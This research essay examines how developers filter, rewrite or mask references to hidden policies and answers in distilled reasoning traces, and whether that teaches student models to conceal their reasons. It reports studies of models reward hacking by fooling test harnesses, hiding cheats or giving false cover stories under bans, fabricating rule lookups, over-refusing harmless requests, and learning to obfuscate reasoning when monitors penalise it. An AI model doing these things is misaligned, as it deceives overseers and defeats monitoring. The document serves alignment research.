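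This second argument favours a related method, inoculation prompting, over recontextualization. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, such as an instruction to hard-code the solution. In reinforcement learning, the request is also present while the model writes, so no text is removed and the statement "the instructions allow this" in a trace is true. Azarbal called the argument a very clear story for how inoculation might do better. She has also pointed out its weakness, that asking for cheating makes cheating more common in the first place.

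The results for inoculation in reinforcement learning are mixed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a prompt in favour of cheating reduced cheating only partly and inconsistently on coding tasks, and eliminated most of the accuracy gains from training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and it too describes the protection against reward hacking as partial. These results don't compare inoculation with recontextualization, so they don't show which is better.

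Whether the defiant traces matter depends partly on how many there are. If a warning cuts cheating from 30 answers in 100 to 10, each remaining cheat would have to do three times as much damage to cancel the benefit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models tested, though never to zero. The reduction can be much smaller under sustained reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on hard programming problems with a test system that was easy to fool. The system prompt described three ways to fool it, such as ending the process before any test could fail, and then either requested cheating, forbade it or added nothing. Forbidding cheating delayed it and modestly reduced it, but almost all the programs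 that passed were still cheats.

Hu and colleagues also had a judge model read the reasoning behind each confirmed cheat. The table gives the percentage of cheats where the reasoning openly described the trick.

| Model | Asked to cheat | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0% | 20.3% | 4.3% |
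| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3% | 100.0% | 88.6% |

Three of the four models almost never openly described their cheating when it broke a rule. The rule only partly explains this. The larger Qwen model hid its cheating just as thoroughly with no instruction either way, and only the smaller one switched from almost always disclosing its cheating to almost always hiding it when cheating was banned. A model can also describe a trick without admitting that it breaks a rule, so these figures don't show how often a model reasons that it will cheat anyway. They do suggest that models that cheat under a ban more often stay silent or give a cover story than openly defy the rule.

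A model can base its excuse for cheating on the warning against it. When the system prompt said that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would use such tricks, the smaller Qwen model gave its cheating a false, respectable purpose in 61.2% of cases. Hu and colleagues found that it still recognised the tricks as cheating when they asked about code in general, but tended to describe its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. If a developer deleted the warning and trained on a trace that said, "To prevent reward hacking, I'll end the process before the tests run," the student would learn both the trick and the excuse, and the excuse would refer to a concern that did not appear in its prompt.

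Hu and colleagues trained their models with the same prompts the models had when writing their reasoning, so the experiment shows how a ban affects reasoning but not what a student learns from that reasoning once the ban is removed. In the experiments that did delete a warning, cheating fell, and the researcher who raised the worry about defiant traces acknowledges that the method's effects have been positive so far. The worry is more serious for long reinforcement learning runs, where a ban may prevent little of the cheating and mainly change how the model explains it.

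## How are such traces filtered, rewritten or avoided?

A developer who doesn't want a student model to write "I was told not to hard-code" can intervene at any stage, from the prompt used to generate the trace to the prompt given to the finished model. Most published pipelines combine several steps, and the papers report only the overall result, so the effect of a single step is often unknown.

### Instructions to the generating model

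The easiest step is to add a line to the generation prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang's line, "think of these policies as your memory", changes how the teacher words a citation. Other prompts forbid any mention of the instructions.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-CoT*, included such a ban in one baseline when they trained models to answer questions about long, unfamiliar documents. Each question had a reference answer and a rubric of about seven criteria. The teacher model received both, with instructions not to mention them and to use the document as "the apparent source of evidence". Students fine-tuned on these traces did slightly worse than before training. On 1,899 test tasks, a 4-billion-parameter student's solve rate fell from 9.06% to 8.59%, and a 3-billion-parameter student's fell from 3.04% to 2.71%. Each drop is fewer than ten tasks, so the traces evidently didn't help,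 but they may not have done harm.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a generator a question and its finished answer, and had it write reasoning to connect the two. Telling the generator not to reveal the answer until the end barely lowered the overlap in wording between trace and answer, from 41.9 to 40.2 on a normalised scale. The trace also came to depend more on the answer. A score for how much seeing the answer reduces the generator's uncertainty about each next token rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling someone not to think of a white bear, because a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The scores fit that explanation but don't test it directly.

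Training on these traces lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's score on multi-turn conversations from 38.2 without the ban to 35.5 with it, and to 33.0 when the ban included threats. Its score on single requests rose slightly, from 50.8 to 51.5 and then 52.8. A policy reveals less than an answer does, so a ban on mentioning a policy might lower scores less.

Peng and colleagues had more success with a positive instruction. The generator first writes a skeleton, which is a list of steps labelled "plan", "inference", "evaluation" and so on. Each step has a summary that leaves out the values, such as "calculate the ratio". The generator then writes the trace from the skeleton. This lowered the overlap score to 30.3 and the dependence score to 33.3, and raised the student's multi-turn score to 39.4. Peng and colleagues tested the method with answers, not policies, but for the email example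 a skeleton might read "work out whose account it is, decide whether to help, look for an alternative".

### Showing the generator less

A generator can't quote text it was never given. In the main method of Jin and colleagues, the teacher starts with only the document and the question. A judge model, which has the reference answer and the full rubric, checks the result. If the result fails, the developer reveals one failed criterion and the teacher tries again, for at most five rounds, without ever receiving the reference answer.

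The larger student's score rose from 9.06% to 12.85% with the full pipeline, and to 11.07% without this stage. But the stage both limits what the teacher sees and checks its work, so the 1.78-point difference can't all be credited to fewer leaks. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it uses six teacher models and may repeat each attempt several times.

A developer could first let the teacher answer the email request without any policy. If the teacher refused with a lecture, the developer would show it only rule 2, so the new trace could cite at most one rule. But this would work against deliberative alignment, in which the student is meant to learn the rules from the traces.

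*MASS* (2026) applies a similar idea to on-policy self-distillation. It makes several versions of the reference solution, each with different random spans hidden, and averages the teacher's predictions over them. Averaging lowers the probability of tokens that depend on one particular span. The phrase "The reference solution says" would probably still appear, because every version still contains a solution. Robert and Qader suggest choosing what to show in the first place by the rule that hidden information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

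Penaloza and colleagues train the teacher too, and penalise it for writing text to which the student assigns low probability. This discourages phrases such as "The policy says" without requiring a list of forbidden words. Like *DemoPSD*, though, the penalty can suppress the refusals that the policy is meant to teach.

### Discarding traces

Developers can search finished traces for telltale phrases, as *IdeaAnchor* did with "the rubric says". Jin and colleagues discard any trace that explicitly mentions a reference answer, a rubric or an "oracle" judgement. The same step also discards truncated and malformed traces, and it removed 897 of 25,060 traces. They don't report how many of the 897 mentioned hidden material, but it was at most 3.6% of all traces.

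Keyword searches are easy to run but crude. A search for "policy" would miss "I'm not allowed to help with this" and would discard a harmless trace about a shop's returns policy. A judge model can take the meaning into account. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) prints a prompt that has Claude 4 Sonnet read the system prompt, the user's prompt and the trace, then answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the trace explicitly reasons about how the two prompts relate. A developer could adapt this prompt to check whether a trace refers to an instruction that is missing from the training prompt.

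Judges can also look specifically for false references. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the STAR-1 team) give a model a tool for looking up safety rules. They noticed that models sometimes made up rules and claimed to have looked them up. So during reinforcement learning, a judge checks each response written without a lookup for claims such as "The database confirms..." or "Based on the API response...", and any response that contains one gets a reward of zero. They don't report how often this happened or what effect the penalty had on its own.

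The strictest documented filter comes from research on subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to check whether a maths solution refers to a certain animal, "however subtle" the reference. The filter keeps a solution only if GPT-4.1 gives the answer "no reference" a probability of at least 99.999999%. This threshold must discard many solutions that don't refer to the animal, but that is acceptable because the experiment is meant to show that a trait can spread without any visible mention, and one overlooked mention could undermine the result.

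### Accurate references or no references?

A filter can keep only the traces that cite the removed rules accurately. It would keep "Rule 1 says I must refuse" if rule 1 requires refusal, and discard "Rule 7 says I must refuse" if rule 7 doesn't. The judge needs the removed text to check this. STAR-1 used a similar check, scoring whether each trace applied only the relevant rules. This kind of filter suits a fixed policy that the student can memorise and that the developer wants it to recall.

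A filter against all references discards both sentences. It suits cases where the student can never reconstruct the removed text, such as a reference solution, a grading rubric or a policy that differs between customers. An accuracy filter would be wrong for these cases because it would keep "the reference solution says 'No'" whenever the quotation was correct, which would train the student to quote solutions it can't see. But for deliberative alignment, a filter against all references would discard most of the useful traces.

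Some published pipelines report filters that don't check for references to missing instructions. Pathmanathan and Huang's classifier checks whether a response is safe, not what it cites. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training data generated with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning often mentions a policy. One of its filters removes outputs in the wrong format, and another removes questions about the model itself. Neither would catch "according to policy" in the reasoning behind an ordinary reply, so the new model could learn the phrase from gpt-oss-120b.

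### What gets through

Suppose 800 of 1,000 traces mention the removed text, and a filter catches 95% of those. It discards 760 traces and leaves 240, of which 40, or one in six, still mention the text. By the averaging argument, the student will learn to mention it about that often. To bring the share down to 1%, the filter would have to catch all but two of the 800.

Lowering the citation rate before filtering helps more. If only 200 of the 1,000 traces cited the text, the same filter would leave 10 of them among 810 remaining traces, or 1.2%. Running the filter a second time would probably help less, because the traces it missed probably use wording it can't detect.

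Discarding traces that cite the policy also changes the mix of requests that remain, because a teacher probably cites its policy most often when the decision is difficult. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 requests are easy and 400 are borderline, and that the teacher cites the policy on 70% of the easy requests and 95% of the borderline ones.

| Traces | Easy requests | Borderline requests | Total |
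|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the teacher | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Citing the policy | 420 | 380 | 800 |
| Left after filtering, still citing | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Left after filtering, not citing | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Borderline requests fall from 40% of the data to 16% (39 of 240). Nearly half of the traces for those 39 requests still cite the policy, compared with about a tenth of the traces for easy requests. The student model therefore sees few borderline requests, and learns to cite the missing policy mainly when it handles them.

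*Hint Tuning* (2026) found a similar skew when it filtered maths traces for correct answers. Only 421 of about 1,000 traces passed, and the filter mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems. Training on the filtered set gave lower scores than training on the full set, with 43.3% against 50.0% on one competition and 33.3% against 53.3% on another. The smaller number of examples may explain part of the gap, and each competition has only 30 problems.

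A developer can reduce the skew by sampling several traces for each request and keeping one that passes. Jin and colleagues did this with their six teachers. Six traces for each of the 4,179 questions in their final dataset would be 25,074, almost exactly the number they started with, so filtering seems to have removed hardly any questions. Sampling several traces works less well when nearly every trace cites the text. At the rates in the table, all six attempts would cite the policy on 74% of borderline requests and 12% of easy ones.

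### Rewriting the sentences

Rewriting avoids the skew because every request can stay in the data. In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to teach safety reasoning to models that handle images. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, reads only text, so another model captioned each picture. The generation prompt contained the caption, the question, a safety regulation for the relevant category of harm, and definitions of "Allowed", "Disallowed" and "Safe Completion" requests. It also included the instruction to "suppose you saw this picture", but some traces still contained the phrase "according to the caption".

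A second model, DeepSeek-V3, then edited the traces with help from human annotators. Its prompt instructs it to return nothing if the trace and the reference answer disagree on whether to refuse. Otherwise, it should remove the heading "Safety Chain of Thought" and any final answer inside the trace, keep informal phrases such as "let me think", and replace "caption" with "image" so that the sentence still makes sense.

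Changing "caption" to "image" usually makes a false statement true, because the student is given the image. But the teacher was not, so if the caption wrongly mentioned a knife, the edited trace would contain "the image shows a knife", and the student would learn to describe something that isn't there.

The editing prompt has no step for references to the regulations, and the trained models still produce such references. When asked for a slogan for a livestreamed attempt to eat a huge pile of burgers, one model generates reasoning that "under the safety regulations" it can't encourage dangerous activities. Another model's reasoning places a request about disrupting air traffic control under "Disallowed Requests", a heading from the deleted prompt. Lou and colleagues don't count these references or report a version without the editing step, so the step's effect on them is unknown.

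An editor could delete "Rule 1 says I must refuse" from the email example, but that would leave the refusal without a stated reason. The editor could instead replace it with "The account belongs to someone else, so I should refuse." This reads better, but the teacher didn't write it or use it to reach its decision. The sentences that follow were also based on the original wording and may no longer fit.

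A model that edits traces can add a lot to them. Wang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Haiku clean up their traces, instructing it to make minimal changes and never to refer to a lookup's results before the lookup happens. They also instructed it to lengthen the safety analysis and to "randomly" insert a remark that a request seems normal but deserves a check "for maximum rigor". A student trained on these traces learns to give that reason for consulting the rules, though no model reached it by working on the request.

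A more thorough option is to replace the whole trace. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the teacher's answer and uses a second model to write new reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. A critic is trained to distinguish these traces from real ones, and the second model is trained to write traces that the critic classifies as real. If the developer removed the policy before this step, the new trace could not quote it. But the second model starts from a finished answer, as in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, and has to justify a refusal without access to the rule behind it.

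Rewriting can lose data too. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), two models restated traces from Google's Gemini, each in its own style. The researchers discarded every output with formatting errors, which left 599 examples for one model and 387 for the other. If long or difficult traces fail more often, the remaining data will again be skewed toward short or easy ones.

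### Leaving text out of the loss

A developer can also keep a sentence in the trace but not train the student to produce it. Shenfeld and colleagues did this for the first few tokens of each answer. For "Rule 1 says I must refuse", the developer would set the loss on those words to zero. The student would still read the sentence as context and learn to write what follows it. The finished model seldom writes the masked sentence itself, so it has had less practice at continuing from the text it does write. The student is still trained to produce any citation the developer misses.

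Deleting the passage altogether avoids that mismatch, but how much this harms the trained model may depend on where the passage is. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on only the beginning and end of each trace did better on average than models trained on full traces. Cutting off the beginning or the end led to worse results or very small gains. Removing citations from the middle of a long trace may therefore do little harm, but removing a rule cited in the second sentence, as in the email example, may do more.

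Removing the whole trace prevents any citation in it from reaching the student. In experiments by Lou and colleagues, attacks that hide harmful text in an image succeeded against one model 84.8% of the time before training, 12.2% after training with traces, and 28.6% after training on answers alone. On a different set of attacks, training on answers alone did slightly better than training with traces (6.7% against 8.9%). Training on answers alone also made the models prone to curt refusals.

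In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues use the hidden text only to set the size of each token's update. The student writes the trace, and its tokens become more likely if its answer is correct and less likely if it is wrong. They prove that a phrase the student would never write gets no reinforcement, however strongly the teacher favours it. But real models give almost every phrase some small probability. If a student wrote "the reference solution says" before a correct answer, the update would reinforce the phrase, and the hidden text could make that update larger.

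### Keeping the rules available

The remaining option is to let the finished model read the rules, so that its references to them are true. The simplest way is to leave the policy in the prompt, but this brings back the problems that led developers to delete it. Wang and colleagues instead wrote a document of 107 rules in 21 categories and gave the model a tool that returns the few rules most relevant to a query. When the model identifies a possible problem, it searches the document, reads the results and continues reasoning. During fine-tuning, the retrieved rules stay in the context but are excluded from the loss, so the student learns to retrieve and apply rules without having to memorise them.

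The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The first column is the average over five safety tests, the second is the average over five sets of harmless requests that sound risky, and the last is the average score on maths, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the tool | 96.6% | 22.7% | 83.2% |
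| STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| STAR-1 with harmless requests added | 84.7% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| Tool, fine-tuning only | 97.2% | 15.0% | 81.3% |
| Tool, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% | 80.8% |

Access to the rules made the untrained model safe but overcautious, and most of the improvement on harmless requests came from reinforcement learning. STAR-1 had no reinforcement learning stage, so the last row is not a fair test of retrieval against memory. One printed example, in which a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, does show the difference. The STAR-1 model recalls a policy section on harassment, concludes that the request might belittle her, and refuses. The model with the tool reads the rules, concludes that they don't apply, and gives advice about the game.

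To isolate the effect of the tool, Wang and colleagues made a second dataset in which Claude replaced phrases such as "I should retrieve the relevant safety policies" with "According to my safety guidelines...", so the traces referred to rules the model could no longer read. After the same two stages of training, the model trained on this dataset had the lowest reasoning score of the four versions they compared. The missing rules may not be the only cause of the low score, because the second dataset also went through an extra round of rewriting and used a different sample of requests.

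Retrieval makes each response slower, and reinforcement learning tends to make a model look up rules more and more often. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each lookup on a harmless request, the model stopped looking up rules for them within 50 training steps. Giving more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer, looking up rules or answering directly, kept the lookup rate steadier. The references are also true only while the model has the retrieval tool. Without it, "I've retrieved the safety policies" is another citation of text the model can't see.

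## Does removing the mention hide the real reason?

An editor who replaces "Rule 1 says I must refuse" with "The account belongs to someone else, so I should refuse" keeps the refusal but changes the explanation for it. One objection is that this teaches the student to hide its reasons. The argument goes like this:

1. The teacher has a policy in its prompt, and its answer depends partly on that policy.
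2. The teacher mentions the policy in its trace.
3. The developer deletes the mention and keeps the answer.
4. The trace now leaves out something that helped to produce the answer.
5. Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to write traces like this one.
6. The student therefore learns to give reasons that are not its own.

Step 6 doesn't follow from the other five steps. It is about the student, whereas step 4 is about the trace and the model that wrote it. The student never has the policy in its prompt, so it can't leave the policy out the way the edited trace does. It may learn only what to write about email accounts. For step 6 to be true, the student would have to learn a broader habit, such as not mentioning whatever has influenced it.

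### Testing the two claims

Researchers call a trace faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. To check step 4, a developer can sample the teacher with and without the policy. In an earlier made-up example, the policy raised refusals from 60 in 100 attempts to 95. If the policy never turned a refusal into help, about 35 of the 95 refusals (37%) depended on it, and the edited traces for those refusals omit a reason that changed the answer. The teacher would have refused in the other 60 cases even without the policy.

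What the editor writes in place of the mention also matters. "The account belongs to someone else" is incomplete but not false, since that fact is why rule 1 applied. A false reason would be worse. Suppose a shop's assistant has a policy against recommending rival brands and writes, "The policy says not to suggest other brands, so I'll suggest ours," and an editor changes this to "Ours suits this customer best." The new reason played no part in the decision, and a student that repeats it will mislead customers.

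Evidence for step 6 has to come from the student, since showing that the training traces were misleading is not enough. A researcher would expose the student to some unrelated influence, check whether its reasoning mentions the influence, and compare the student with a copy trained on unedited traces.

### Traces written with the answer in view

The clearest evidence that a trace's origin can affect a student model comes from an experiment on mathematics problems. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, solve the same 935 problems under two prompts, one containing only the problem and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They kept only the traces that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned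 one copy of the model on each set. In both cases, the training prompt contained only the problem.

The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, almost the same as the model's score before training. The other copy, trained on traces written with the answer in view, scored 78.9%. On harder problems from the AIME, an American school competition, they scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively. The two copies did equally well on the easiest MATH-500 problems. Trace length doesn't explain the result. The traces written with the answer in view were shorter, but when Lee and colleagues cut the other traces to the same lengths, the copy trained on them still scored 95.0%.

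The correctness filter missed the problem because it checked only the final answer. If a model can't see the answer beforehand, reaching it is a sign that the reasoning was sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's attempts are sound, and that 95% of the sound attempts and 10% of the unsound ones reach the correct answer. Keeping only correct answers leaves a set that is about 90% sound. If the model can see the answer, nearly all attempts of both kinds reach it, so the filtered set is still only about half sound. The same thing happened with code, where every program in the training data passed its tests, but the student trained on traces written with a solution in view scored 9.5 points lower on one benchmark.

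The student trained on these traces also learned to give its answer early. Lee and colleagues call a trace "answer-first" if the final answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning. This was true of 47.4% of the training traces written with the answer in view and 26.6% of the others. On new problems, with no answer in the prompt, the rates were 48.7% for the student trained on the first set and 36.5% for the student trained on the second. Part of this difference arises because the first student wrote longer traces, so a fifth of its reasoning covers more text. On problems that the students solved correctly, the gap was 9.4 points, but it fell to between 2.3 and 4.4 points when Lee and colleagues replaced the first fifth with a fixed number of characters.

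This partly supports step 6, because the student learned to write like a model that already knows the answer. But it isn't evidence of misreporting. The student had no hidden answer to conceal, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether it would admit that something in its prompt had influenced it.

Most of the harm also came from the request to argue towards the answer rather than from seeing it. With the answer still visible, the students scored 93.7% and 94.3% under two instructions that were more neutral, and 90.7% under an instruction to work the problem out first and state the answer only at the end. A safety policy usually asks the model to apply rules to a request, which is closer to the neutral instructions, but a policy that fixes the verdict in advance and asks the model to justify it would be closer to the request to argue towards the answer.

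In one experiment, deleting a mention of the answer improved training. A student trained on the 438 traces that stated the answer early scored only 64.2%. Lee and colleagues then cut the single line where the answer first appeared in each trace, typically about 1.4% of the text, and a student trained on the shortened traces scored 88.8%. A student trained on answer-free attempts at the same problems scored 94.0%. The shortened traces still came from a model that knew the answer, but they gave less sign of it. Deleting a mention can therefore make a trace better for teaching maths but more misleading about how the model produced it.

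Accuracy may also be a poor measure of any harm from edited refusals. Lee and colleagues found no clear loss on multiple-choice tests, where the model selects an option instead of deriving a result. Deciding whether to refuse is arguably more like selecting an option, so a student could keep making good decisions while its stated reasons got worse.

### Using the answer "privately"

Many companies hide their models' reasoning to stop others from training on it. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question and the visible response. Their prompt tells a model to use the response "privately", with "no mention or suggestion that the reference answer was available in advance", and also to write as though working on the problem for the first time.

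They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this better. Each of its 6,928 training pairs contained a genuine trace and a reconstruction for the same question and response, and training favoured the genuine one. The models that wrote the genuine traces had not seen the answer first, so the reconstruction model learned to write as if it hadn't either, even though the answer was in its prompt.

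Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter student model on up to 5,000 maths problems with each kind of trace. The table shows its average gain, in percentage points, across five tests of maths, science and safety. Each row uses responses from a different family of models.

| Source of the responses | Best reconstruction by prompting alone | Trained reconstruction model | Genuine traces |
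|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18.7 | 23.4 | 21.8 |
| Kimi | 16.9 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
| GLM | 16.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| MiMo | 12.9 | 18.1 | 14.4 |

Prompting alone always did worse than genuine traces, which fits the findings of Lee and colleagues. The trained reconstruction model did about as well as genuine traces overall, so a good enough imitation seems to avoid much of the damage. These are single runs with a weak student, and small differences may be noise. Genuine traces also did better on the safety test for three of the four sources and tied on the fourth, though even the students trained on them responded safely to no more than 22% of harmful requests.

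None of these scores measures honesty, and the prompt shows why steps 4 and 6 need separate evidence. The reconstructed trace misrepresents the model that wrote it, which had the answer from the start. But a student that writes the same way really is seeing the problem for the first time. The instruction to "think of these policies as your memory" similarly produces wording that suits the student better than the teacher. Shen and colleagues warn that their traces are not verbatim records of a model's internal reasoning. Anyone who used the traces to study how the original models solve problems would be misled.

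### Penalising a mention

Reinforcement learning offers stronger evidence that models can learn to leave things out. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in which a monitor that could read a coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of instances of two common tricks for skipping tests, while one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs caught 60%. Baker and colleagues then made the reasoning monitor's verdict part of the reward for a different agent. At first, this improved the agent's work without increasing its cheating. With more training, the agent learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating.

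Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) looks back at a small training run, not part of any production model, where a penalty for shortcuts had also been applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

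Most hacks were still visible in the reasoning at the end, though in fewer words, so the 61% fall does not mean that the model admitted to 61% fewer hacks. If the features in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80.

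A repeated penalty is riskier than a single filter. Suppose, for example, that a model cheats openly in 27 of 100 attempts, cheats silently in 3 and is honest in 70. If a developer discards every attempt that mentions cheating, 73 examples remain, and about 4% of them are silent cheats. Training on the remaining examples should reduce cheating, because the filter removed most of the cheating answers along with the reasoning that mentioned cheating.

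Now suppose a silent cheat earns a reward of 1, an open cheat earns 0, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average because it sometimes fails. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%. With open cheating penalized, silent cheating earns the highest reward, so its share rises to 8% of attempts after one round, 58% after five and 98% after ten.

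So Google's result is weak evidence about a single filter that discards whole examples. It is more relevant if the developer repeatedly samples from the student, filters and trains again, because each round selects for whatever the filter missed. Editing the examples can be riskier than either. If the developer removed the incriminating sentences from the 27 open cheats but kept their answers, 30 of the 100 examples would be silent cheats after one step. Even removing the cheating answers doesn't remove all of the influence, as the experiments with deleted encouragements to cheat showed.

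Models also have less reason to hide policy citations than shortcuts. The penalised model gained by hiding a shortcut because the grader would have penalised it. A student that refuses to help with a break-in gains nothing by hiding the rule behind its refusal, unless the developer penalises citations too. The reinforcement learning results therefore show that models learn concealment when it is rewarded, not that a student learns it just from training on traces that lack citations.

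Unedited reasoning isn't guaranteed to be faithful either. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that is rewarded for finishing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Baum argues that if breaking the rule still earns more on average, training can favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent argues its way to a convenient conclusion, even if the reward never grades the reasoning. The paper analyses incentives and is not an experiment, but its argument implies that a student could give misleading reasons even if nobody edited its training traces.

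### Why the mention may be the less honest version

A student that has absorbed rule 1 may refuse without mentioning the rule, much as people who would never open someone else's letters seldom say who taught them not to. Its refusal comes from its weights, and if they make the refusal depend on who owns the account, "The account belongs to someone else" may be its real reason. A developer can check by changing the request so that the account belongs to the user. If the student then helps, ownership mattered, but if it still refuses, it may be reacting to the word "password", and ownership may not be the real reason.

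By the same standard, "The policy says I must refuse" is often the more doubtful sentence. The prompt contains no policy, and readers can't look up an unpublished one, but they can judge whether ownership is a good reason to refuse. A false citation can also mislead them. For example, gpt-oss-20b claimed that deleting its own files would violate a policy. A user might believe that the company has such a rule, and a developer might waste time searching the system prompt for it.

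The student also can't learn a hidden reason that didn't affect its training data. Suppose two policies led to the same answers on the same requests, and an editor gave both sets of answers the same reasoning. The two training files would be identical, so the students would learn the same thing. The policies can affect the students differently only if they lead to different decisions or to other differences in the text.

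Still, unlike a sincere reason, the mention shows readers that the developer's rule was involved, so they know where to complain. In the shop example, that is what the customer most needs to know. Removing the mention seems easiest to defend when the reason behind the rule is also the reason given to the user, and hardest when the rule serves someone else's interests.

### An experiment to decide between them

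A researcher could have a teacher model answer a set of requests with a policy in its prompt, then prepare four versions of the traces. The first would keep the citations of the policy. The second would replace each citation with the fact that made the rule apply, such as who owns the account. The third would replace each citation with a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The fourth would keep the citations but rephrase other sentences, to check whether editing alone has an effect. A fifth set would come from a teacher without the policy, matched to the others so that it contained the same decisions. The researcher would then train a separate copy of the same model on each set, without the policy in the prompt.

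The next step is to see whether the copies admit to unrelated influences, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) provides a suitable test. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as one that appeals to a model's tendency to agree with the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the model's family and training method predicted them better than its size did. Training therefore plausibly affects how readily a model admits an influence, though models from different developers differ in many other ways.

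If the second copy acknowledged hints less often than the first, fourth and fifth, that would support step 6, because omitting the source would have been enough to teach a general habit. If only the third copy did worse, the problem would be false reasons, and developers could safely replace citations with true reasons. If the first and fourth copies acknowledged hints more often than the fifth, and the second matched the fifth, citations teach a model to name its influences, and removing them only loses that benefit. The researcher should also count how often each copy reports a hint that isn't there, since a model trained to cite missing policies might do this too.

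Young's test would probably be large enough, since it produced 10,276 changed answers, or about 860 per model. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in acknowledgements from 60% to 50% would require roughly 390 changed answers per copy. Comparing the six kinds of hint separately would require a larger test. Each version would also need several training runs, because results can vary between runs. When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller student three times on each set of traces, the harm from seeing the answer was 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points. The same judge should assess all copies, because Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

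The hint test covers only influences in the prompt, and a model might report those well but have no access to what training put into its weights. A second test could start from a policy of refusing every question about passwords. When someone is locked out of their own account, the edited traces would give the reason as "This account may belong to someone else." The student would learn to refuse all such questions and cite doubts about ownership. The researcher could then test it on requests where the user has already proved ownership. If it still refused and gave the same reason, it would have learned a false explanation for its behaviour. A control copy, trained on the same refusals with "I don't help with passwords" as the reason, would show whether the editing caused this.
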